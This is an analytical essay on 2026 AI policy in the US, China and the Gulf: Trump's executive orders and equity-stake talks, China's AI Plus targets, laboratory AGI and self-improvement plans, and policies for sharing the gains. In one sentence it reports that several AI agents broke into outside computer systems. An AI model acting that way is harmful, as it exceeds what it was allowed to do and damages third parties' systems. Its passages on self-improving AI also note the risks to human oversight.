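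Trump was also due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government 90 days to review the most powerful models before release. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had phoned to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

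Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. In return they get confidentiality and help choosing those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* notes that the NSA's benchmark will be secret, and calls the participants "voluntold", meaning that someone else volunteered them. There is some truth in this, because a company that hopes to sell to the military has good reason to take part.

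Three days later, Buntz reports, Trump raised the possibility of AI companies giving some of their shares to the public. The idea seems to have come from the industry. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Trump had been discussing a stake with OpenAI for more than a year, which would mean the talks began before the Intel deal. Altman had reportedly suggested using the shares to start the public wealth fund that OpenAI later proposed. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, worth about $42 billion at its June valuation. The news site NOTUS reported that officials had talked to several companies, but Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

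By the autumn, Trump had not decided whether the government should take shares in the AI laboratories. In an interview with TIME on 28 September, he ruled out nationalising them but said of taking shares, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government would receive part of the companies' future value. Nobody has said publicly what the companies would receive in return, and much of the argument over public shares is about this question.

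The administration needed a response after several AI agents broke into outside computer systems. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

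In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the term he wants officials to use for AI in general. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence undersecretary and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group is building a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other failures. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

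The government has therefore spent much of 2026 asking companies to volunteer the kind of information that Biden had ordered them to provide. The accord also resembles the promises that companies made to Biden in July 2023. The government and the companies have been in much closer contact since then, but the government's legal power over frontier models has not grown.

### The race with China as a lobbying argument

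The phone calls of May 2026 are the clearest case of an argument that companies have used for almost a decade. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

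Companies have since used the argument about competition with China to support very different requests. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, warned Congress about Chinese military spending on AI and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Opponents of SB 1047 told Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China gain the lead.

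Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that Chinese laboratories fall further behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia would like them as customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may well be sincere, as he has made the security case at length. But politicians who accept that there is a race still have to decide which company is right about export controls.

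The companies reply that they did not invent the rivalry. China's 2017 plan did aim for world leadership by 2030, and DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, much sooner than many Americans had expected a Chinese competitor. Altman wrote in 2024 that a democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. Amodei has argued that democracies "must have better models than those in China" to prevail. Even Transformer, which considers the race narrative overstated, accepts that some of its proponents have legitimate concerns.

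The reply is convincing about the rivalry but much less so about the policies. Transformer's main objection is that Beijing's plans treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that nobody there has gathered the country's computing power for a state-led push to AGI. But China could still overtake American companies in military or commercial uses without such a push, so the objection doesn't refute the companies' case. A better test is what a company would lose under a particular rule. A 90-day review would have delayed a model's release and some revenue, but the company could still have trained its next model in the meantime. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks needed to show that the delay itself would help China, and nothing in Buntz's account suggests that anyone asked them to.

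### Is this the Chinese or the Gulf model?

Talk of "state capitalism" tends to merge several questions that have different answers. The table compares the position in late 2026.

| | United States | China | Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | Company boards, with some security aims from the White House | Party and State Council, while firms choose their methods | Ruling families |
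| Who owns the main developers? | Private shareholders | Mostly founders and private investors, with a growing share for state funds | State funds, with some foreign partners |
| Who can refuse? | Companies, at the risk of losing federal business | Companies, rarely in public | Mainly foreign partners and suppliers |
| Who bears the losses? | Shareholders and lenders | State funds, local governments, private investors and founders | The state's own funds |

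The United States remains far from China in how the state sets goals for AI. No federal document specifies what OpenAI should build or sets a target for how many factories should use its products. Influence often runs from companies to government, as the careers of Trump's advisers suggest. Transformer notes that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI.

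American companies can still refuse the government, although doing so may hurt them. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued the government, which would be almost unthinkable for a Chinese laboratory in the same position. The company was not one of the eight that signed up for the classified networks in May, but by late September Amodei was having dinner with Trump.

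The United States has moved furthest towards partnership by taking stakes in companies, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it brings. The government holds about 10% of Intel but has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Its only real leverage is an option to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. In U.S. Steel, by contrast, a single "golden share" lets the president veto plant closures and moving the headquarters. Chinese officials use a similar device. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought just 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 5% stake in OpenAI could therefore bring almost no control or a great deal, depending on the rights attached to it.

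By July 2026 the Trump administration had announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies, in sectors from rare earths to energy. The closest comparison for a passive government stake is probably in Europe. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point out that public bodies own parts of Volkswagen and Renault, and few people would say that Germany or France is copying China.

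The one real resemblance to the Gulf is that American AI policy, like Abu Dhabi's, now depends heavily on personal dealings among a few people, in this case the president and a small group of executives. Three men stopped an executive order by telephone, and no court can enforce a pact that is "morally binding". China's system of official targets is much more bureaucratic. A company can profit from personal access while it lasts, but it can't rely on that access when planning ten years of construction.

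### The dispute over public shares

Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, is the best-known opponent of public ownership inside Trump's circle. In ANI's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026), he responds to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would transfer half the shares of the largest AI companies to a public fund. Sacks concedes that the idea appeals to people and blames this on the laboratories' chief executives, who keep predicting mass unemployment. But he argues that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He says people will increasingly learn about the world through AI, so a government that controlled it could decide what they see and watch what they do. He expects this to lead to a "CCP-style social credit system".

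The comparison with China is loose, since social credit there consists mostly of separate blacklists and company records, with no single AI-run score for each citizen. His underlying worry is more serious, and it applies fully to a government that owns half of a company and can vote its shares, but hardly at all to one that holds 5% and has promised to vote with the board. A government also doesn't need shares for surveillance. The dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, and the company could refuse partly because the government didn't own it.

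Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst, rejects any government control of AI. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on grounds such as safety, jobs or sharing wealth. His warning that such calls recur is fair, but it doesn't show that they have always been wrong.

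*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a product, and it would find it harder to let the company fail.

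There is some evidence for this suspicion. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. But Friar withdrew the word after an outcry, Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and Sacks said that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Giving away 5% of the company would also be an expensive way to buy protection, though it might look cheap to a board that feared losing 50% under a future government. The evidence is thinner for Anthropic, which has denied that any talks took place.

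Public ownership could also drive away the companies' foreign customers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, predicted that no one would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Intel warned its investors in 2025 that having the government as a large shareholder might harm its foreign business, which then brought in about three-quarters of its revenue. Marcus probably overstates the effect, because foreign governments already know that Washington can put pressure on American companies without owning them. Still, public ownership would give a European ministry one more reason to choose the French laboratory Mistral over OpenAI.

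Wilkins and Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, defend public equity by arguing that a few companies are remaking work and public debate, and that citizens should have a say in how they do it. In their view, public shareholdings elsewhere have limited how many jobs moved abroad and brought companies closer to national interests. They also point to the returns. By July 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth five times what it had paid, and Trump later put the gain at about $60 billion.

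The Intel deal is weaker evidence than its defenders hope. The government bought when the company was struggling and its shares were cheap, whereas OpenAI, as Basu noted, was reportedly seeking new funding in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but a public budget that came to rely on them would suffer in a crash. More seriously, the two promised benefits need different kinds of stake. Passive shares can bring in money without giving citizens any influence, while shares with real voting power would give a president the control that Sacks fears. Wilkins and Tucker themselves complain that the deals so far involved little or no public debate. Until Congress decides who would vote the shares and where the money would go, whoever is president would hold the influence.

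### Chinese laboratories and private capital

Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's best-known model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Transformer, Zhipu raised around $2 billion in total from private rounds and its share offering, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. A listed company has to publish its accounts and answer to shareholders who can sell at any time, whereas local officials rarely sell their stakes. But state funds had already invested in Zhipu before it listed. Outside shareholders may make these companies more careful with money, but they have no control over Beijing's rules on what a chatbot may say.

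## Is superintelligence the goal?

The usual contrast is that American laboratories are trying to build superintelligence while China puts useful AI into factories, phones and clinics. Executives' statements support the American half. Altman wants superintelligence to become cheap and widely available. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Altman is aiming for fully automated AI that builds its own successor in 2028. In January 2026 Amodei described a similar cycle, in which models good enough at coding and research produce the next generation of models. Qian finds that recursive self-improvement has become these laboratories' main theory of how AGI will arrive. If the theory is right, whoever starts the cycle first will pull ahead, and putting AI into shops and hospitals will hardly affect who leads.

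The Chinese side of the contrast relies mainly on AI Plus, in which the State Council set targets for AI adoption but not for AI capabilities.

### What the AI Plus targets measure

The targets of 70% for 2027 and 90% for 2030 refer to what the State Council calls the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The goal of an intelligent economy and society by 2035 has no number. The English translation uses "penetration" for the first target and "adoption" for the second, but the State Council's Chinese original (国务院, 2025) uses *pujilü* for both, a word that means roughly how widespread something is.

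The plan doesn't define what the percentages measure. They could refer to people who own a smart device, companies that use an agent, or new products with AI inside. Smart devices are also a broad category that includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. Under a generous definition, a farmer whose new phone came with an AI assistant would count toward the target even if he never used the assistant. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* found no objective measure behind the figures and called them "more symbolic than rigorous", but expected them to motivate officials anyway. They have done so in Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people. The city's own AI Plus programme, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), promised to pass 70% in 2026, a year early, and 80% in 2027.

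Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a Davos panel in January 2026 that the plan doesn't mention AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. The Chinese text never mentions AGI, but Gong was wrong about chips. The State Council promises to support "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and wants faster progress on very large computing clusters, which laboratories need to train frontier models. Gong added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on diffusion. That is a fair description of the plan, but the plan is an order to officials, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks about AGI.

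Two months later AGI did appear in a national plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan. As Qian quotes it, the government pledges to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. According to a translator's note from CSET, Georgetown University's security and technology research centre, Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI, without implying that it resembles human thought. Qian thinks the new plan makes that reading less likely, because it lists general-purpose models separately. But "explore" is a cautious verb, and AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary.

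### Is AGI already a state goal?

The specialists who disagree about China's ambitions are partly describing different people. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace mainly describes political leaders. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he said that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. In Sheehan's view, China's leaders don't interpret every new result as a sign of how close AGI is, as Americans do. Still, he said AI is now "far and away" the technology they care about most. The Brookings analysis *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar argument. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has also contrasted China's practical uses of AI with an American search for answers to philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

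The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite, tracing AGI from a research topic in the 2017 plan to what it calls an explicit policy goal. Its best evidence comes from institutions. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with a person's core mental abilities. In 2023, the city announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, along with shared computing power and training data. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, covering five kinds of research.

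Jamestown's evidence from national policy is much weaker. It finds "AGI-linked targets" in AI Plus, but the only numerical targets are the two adoption rates. It also counts a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry called for "general large models", although the Five-Year Plan distinguishes such models from AGI. In 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for applications of "general artificial intelligence". Nobody could apply AGI in 2023, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI.

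Xi's words fit either interpretation. In 2018 he urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI, a phrase that the State Council repeated in AI Plus, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "win the advantage" in the field. Jamestown calls the 2025 speech a tacit endorsement of AGI, but a leader who only wanted better factories could have given the same speech. However, the leadership has at least had the idea of AGI explained to it. Qian points out that the Politburo heard at that meeting from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must cope with real physical and social surroundings as well as process data.

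The vocabulary can also obscure how ambitious the research is. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus because the government has asked for adoption. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American researchers would probably call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the institute presented it in terms of agents and adoption targets. How often officials write "AGI" is therefore a poor measure of how much of this research China does.

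Martin Chorzempa, who compared the American and Chinese plans in a piece for DigiChina, is mainly talking about companies. He told Thompson that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other firms have told investors that they are pursuing self-improvement. Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right if the companies want AGI and the politicians want a stronger economy.

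### What the laboratory leaders want

Alibaba's Eddie Wu has gone furthest. He wants to go beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Jamestown quotes him as calling AGI a certainty. He argues that AI cannot improve itself for long on existing data, which contain only what people have already expressed. As AI spreads into the physical world, he says, it can gather new data, build its own training systems and redesign its own models, until it surpasses what people taught it. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial interest in customers expecting to need far more of it.

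The views of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, are known mostly from a leaked 42-page transcript of his meeting with investors on 20 May, which spread online in July 2026. Software transcribed the recording, and AI tidied the text without separating the speakers. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, could find neither the audio nor any public confirmation from DeepSeek. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, checked the transcript with an institutional investor in DeepSeek, which vouched for it. Bloomberg Law also reported in May that Liang had reaffirmed the goal of AGI to investors. The general message is probably reliable, though individual words and numbers may be wrong.

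According to the transcript, DeepSeek works only on AGI and treats its consumer and business products as by-products. Liang compared progress to a staircase. Models learned to reason in written steps in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026. Next is continual learning, in which a model remembers what it has learned on the job. Without this, Liang argued, AI cannot replace an employee, because someone has to supply all the background each time. A model that kept learning could eventually do almost everything people can, including developing its own successor. Capable robots would come after that.

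Another collection of the remarks, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), adds that Liang wants the next model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI. In this version he expects a "gradual singularity", a phrase very close to the title of Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity". Apart from his modest prices and commitment to open source, Liang's plan is similar to what a San Francisco AI company might propose.

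Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has published the most detail about self-improvement. In July its founder, Tang Jie, told staff that the company would put AGI ahead of quick revenue (可, 2026, *巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*). Part of the plan is "fully self training", in which models generate their own training data and rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment. Zhipu raised about HK$39 billion in September. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a report on the company's stock exchange notice, about 60% of the proceeds, roughly $3 billion, is for the next model, the self-training system and the computing power for both. That 60% also pays for the computers that serve ordinary customers, although headlines described all of it as money for recursive self-improvement.

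The results so far are real but limited. In September Tang announced that one of Zhipu's models had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it and had tripled how much work the system could handle, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). The agents could write the code easily but often couldn't tell why a change had made things worse, so engineers gave them quick, lightweight tests that located the fault in a particular piece of code. In one case the agents cut data-transfer overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.

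Tang called this the smallest possible loop of self-improvement and admitted that the full version was still far off, since people still set the goals and review every high-risk change. The system also ran on Chinese chips with immature software and poor documentation, which left plenty to fix. Tripling the speed of a badly tuned system is much easier than designing a more intelligent model. But in November, Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

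Tencent's executives differ in emphasis. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the company's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But at Davos, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, played down the idea of AGI as "one big supersystem" and spoke about different models for different jobs. Executives in the same two roles at Google would probably disagree in the same way.

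The leaders who made these statements also had financial motives. In a July letter responding to swings in MiniMax's share price, its chief executive, Yan Junjie, announced that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. Zhipu's letter came a day later, when early investors in both companies were becoming free to sell their shares. The leaders needed to persuade shareholders that their companies' best years were ahead, much as Altman did when OpenAI was raising money in 2024.

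Chinese executives talk about superintelligence much less often than AGI. jacquesthibs, an AI safety researcher who follows the Chinese debate, has the impression that the companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception. The idea has also reached the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, which warned about an intelligence explosion in November 2026.

### The route through robots

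Qian finds that Chinese researchers who want AGI tend to imagine intelligence growing through contact with the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine software improving software. In the Chinese version, a model first learns to understand images and sounds as well as text. It then acquires a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, the result becomes a training signal that corrects the model, and the cycle repeats. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described almost exactly this sequence.

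Senior scientists hold similar views. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, says that AI needs robotics to understand the physical world, though he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to learn first from people, then from a virtual world and finally from the real one. According to a study by CSET, developers in Wuhan hope that AI will become general by learning from activity throughout the city, avoiding the false information on the internet. Local governments elsewhere have paid for robot "boot camps", where hundreds of machines practise everyday tasks and produce training data.

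This route would be slower because a program can test thousands of changes to its own code in a day, while a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to pick up every plate. Qian expects the Chinese loop to take far longer to close than the months some American executives have predicted.

Qian suggests that China's circumstances helped produce this theory. If AGI depends on automating research with vast computing power, Chinese laboratories are at a disadvantage, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. China has the advantage if AGI depends on robots and factories, because it has a large manufacturing base and, according to Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. American laboratories' preference for software also suits their circumstances, since they have plenty of chips and few factories.

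This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since everyone involved also has scientific reasons. Zhang Bo began working on embodied AI, meaning AI that learns through a body, in the 1980s, long before anyone restricted chips. The explanation also does not easily fit DeepSeek, which is short of computing power and so should favour robots. Liang instead put them last and said world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. This may be partly because DeepSeek makes no hardware and so gains little from China's manufacturing strength.

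Qian acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have no single route and that many are already working hard on coding agents. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Since the spring, the evidence has mostly come from software, with Liang's staircase and Zhipu's self-training. The embodied theory still describes many of China's academic scientists well, but it is less accurate about the companies with the best models.

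### Gulf buyers and the American "SI"

The Gulf states show that a country can buy frontier computing without making superintelligence a national goal. The Emirati and Saudi strategies promise growth beyond oil, trained specialists and a high place in world rankings. At Davos, Hisham Alrayes, who runs the Gulf investment group GFH, praised the Emirates for making AI a compulsory subject in schools.

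Yet the United States has allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. In May 2026 DeepSeek had the equivalent of only about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series, according to 凤凰网科技's selection of Liang's remarks, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). DeepSeek, which works only on AGI, therefore has less computing power than G42 may import for services and foreign tenants. Abu Dhabi does have a financial interest in superintelligence, because MGX owns shares in three of the American laboratories pursuing it and OpenAI will use the Emirati data centres. But if the laboratories never build it, the data centres can still run ordinary AI services.

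The American government has made its aims harder to read by changing its term for AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Two days later, before a meeting with Xi, he wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). An executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use the new term in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

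Trump is using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including systems far less capable than the superintelligence Altman hopes to build. If officials do the same, a program that sorts benefit claims will count as super intelligence. The change is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants machines that surpass the best human experts, and it makes official American statements harder to compare with Chinese ones. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry responded politely, saying it "attaches importance" to the new term.

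The government's policies are a better guide to American goals. The AI Action Plan concentrates on data centres, exports and adoption, and calls on industry to develop a "try-first" culture. National policy is therefore closer to AI Plus than Altman's essays are, and the American ambition to build superintelligence comes mainly from the laboratories.

### Which signs would separate the readings?

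Statements are weak evidence of either country's goals, so it helps to look at how each treats scarce resources. A government that urgently wanted AGI would treat chips and computing power differently from one that mainly wanted widespread adoption of AI.

| Sign | If leaders see AI as a general enabler | If leaders want AGI urgently |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Spread across regions and industries, mostly to serve users | Concentrated in a few laboratories for training and research |
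| Foreign chips | Limits on imports to help domestic chipmakers | Permission for leading laboratories to buy all they can |
| Research programmes | Several modest programmes exploring different methods | A large programme with a deadline and a clear leader |
| Official targets | Adoption and industrial output | Model capability or automated research |

Chip purchases are the clearest sign that Beijing is not rushing towards AGI. Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, but Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to buy it. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, cited remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any. China had earlier turned down a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, treats that refusal as evidence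 that the country is not racing to build AGI.

These refusals could also be explained by a longer timeline. A government planning to reach AGI in ten or fifteen years might accept a delay now so that Huawei and other domestic suppliers have customers. The sacrifice is considerable, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, relays engineers' view that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones. Refusing better chips is therefore good evidence that China is not in a hurry to reach AGI, but much weaker evidence about its long-term ambitions.

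The laboratories are in more of a hurry than the government. Asia Society found that they still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Companies that only wanted cheap tools for factories would have less reason to do this. Liang said DeepSeek was trying to catch up with the Americans using a twentieth of their computing power, and he put the gap at 12 to 18 months. He also believes larger models work better, and said only a lack of resources kept DeepSeek from building bigger ones.

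The distribution of computing power inside China fits Sheehan's view better. Provinces have scattered data centres across the country, many of them half empty, and no public evidence suggests that officials have pooled them for one laboratory. Zhipu does have access to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. But the cluster runs finished models for users, so it is at least as useful for diffusion as for AGI. The government's proposed 2 trillion yuan of data centres could provide stronger evidence either way, depending on who gets to use them.

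State investment is harder to interpret. In June 2026, the national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. Public money now supports a company whose founder says it works only on AGI. But Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, and the other investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The fund's managers may believe in AGI, or they may simply want a stake in China's most famous AI company before its planned share listing.

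The research programmes in Beijing and Shanghai are the strongest evidence for Jamestown's reading, because officials there explicitly chose AGI and described the research they wanted. They also fit the pattern of several programmes exploring different methods. Neither city has set a date for AGI, and national officials still have to report adoption rates.

At the end of 2026, the evidence therefore favours Sheehan's view of the national leadership and Chorzempa's view of the leading laboratories. AGI has become a legitimate aim of Chinese research, with some public money behind it, but Beijing has not given it priority over other policies. Chinese and American laboratories differ less in their aims than is usually suggested, and export controls make their behaviour look more different than it otherwise would. Beijing could still change course quickly. If it approved large purchases of Nvidia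 chips for two or three laboratories, or gave one of them priority access to the new state data centres, Jamestown's case would become much stronger, even if AI Plus kept the same targets.

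## How are the gains supposed to reach people at home?

More capable models and wider adoption make households better off only if the gains reach them as lower prices, wages, public services, government payments or shares in companies. American executives started with lower prices and have lately added payments and shares. China's leaders rely mostly on jobs and public services and are wary of handing out cash. The Gulf monarchies use nearly every method but keep most of the benefits for their own citizens.

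### Lower prices and free access

Andreessen relies almost entirely on competition to lower prices and so spread the gains, and Altman expects intelligence to become cheap in the same way. This approach is attractive because no official has to decide who deserves help and nobody has to apply for it. Several companies already offer a free basic chatbot to anyone with an internet connection.

AI's savings reach households through lower prices only if companies compete and the savings show up in the things people spend most on. Housing takes about a third of the average American household's spending, and AI can't add land to the cities where people want to live. Buyers also need an income, and cheaper software does little to make up for losing a $60,000 salary.

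In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) included a milder proposal, a "right to AI", among policy ideas that the company called "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder's summary, *Less work, equal pay*, the paper compares access to AI with mass literacy and rural electrification and proposes free or low-cost versions. Somebody still has to pay for these versions, and OpenAI began showing advertisements to some of its free users in early 2026.

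The proposal would also enlarge OpenAI's market. Tech Policy Press called the whole paper a "policymercial", pointing to a section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses that specifies no role for state or federal government. The criticism also fits the "right to AI", but it doesn't fit the tax proposals well, since OpenAI would be among the companies paying.

Data centres have pushed up American household electricity bills, according to 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. OpenAI wants data centres to "pay their own way on energy". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei agrees that AI companies should absorb the increases and notes that Anthropic has pledged to do so. But he suspects that people who oppose data centres are often expressing a broader anxiety about what AI will do to their livelihoods.

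### Jobs and wages

China's government relies on jobs more than anything else to share the gains. In AI Plus, the State Council told officials to assess the risks that AI poses to jobs and to favour innovations likely to create them. AI Plus sets precise targets for adoption but none for jobs. The national government does aim to create more than 12 million urban jobs a year, so local officials have reason to worry about layoffs. A mayor may therefore have to answer for both adoption and employment, and AI Plus doesn't specify which takes priority when a factory wants to replace its workers.

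Chinese labour law gives some workers firmer protection. An employer may dismiss someone if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, which it could have foreseen and planned for. Employers in this position should first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post. The ruling doesn't protect graduates whom companies never hire, and it gives little protection to delivery riders and others who work without an ordinary labour contract.

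American executives mostly propose paying employers and workers to keep people in work. Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and would accept some economic inefficiency to slow it. One of his ideas is wage insurance. If a worker who earned $60,000 can find only a $40,000 job, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. This gives the worker a reason to take the new job quickly and saves the government money on unemployment benefits.

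Anthropic (2026) set out the details in an Economic Policy Framework, which ties each measure to a level of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
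| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with basic income and wealth funds as possibilities |

In its framework, Anthropic is unusually open about the weak evidence for some of its proposals. One American study found that wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, but trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Anthropic also warns that some of these measures could do harm if demand for labour fell permanently, because they would tie people's incomes even more closely to having a job.

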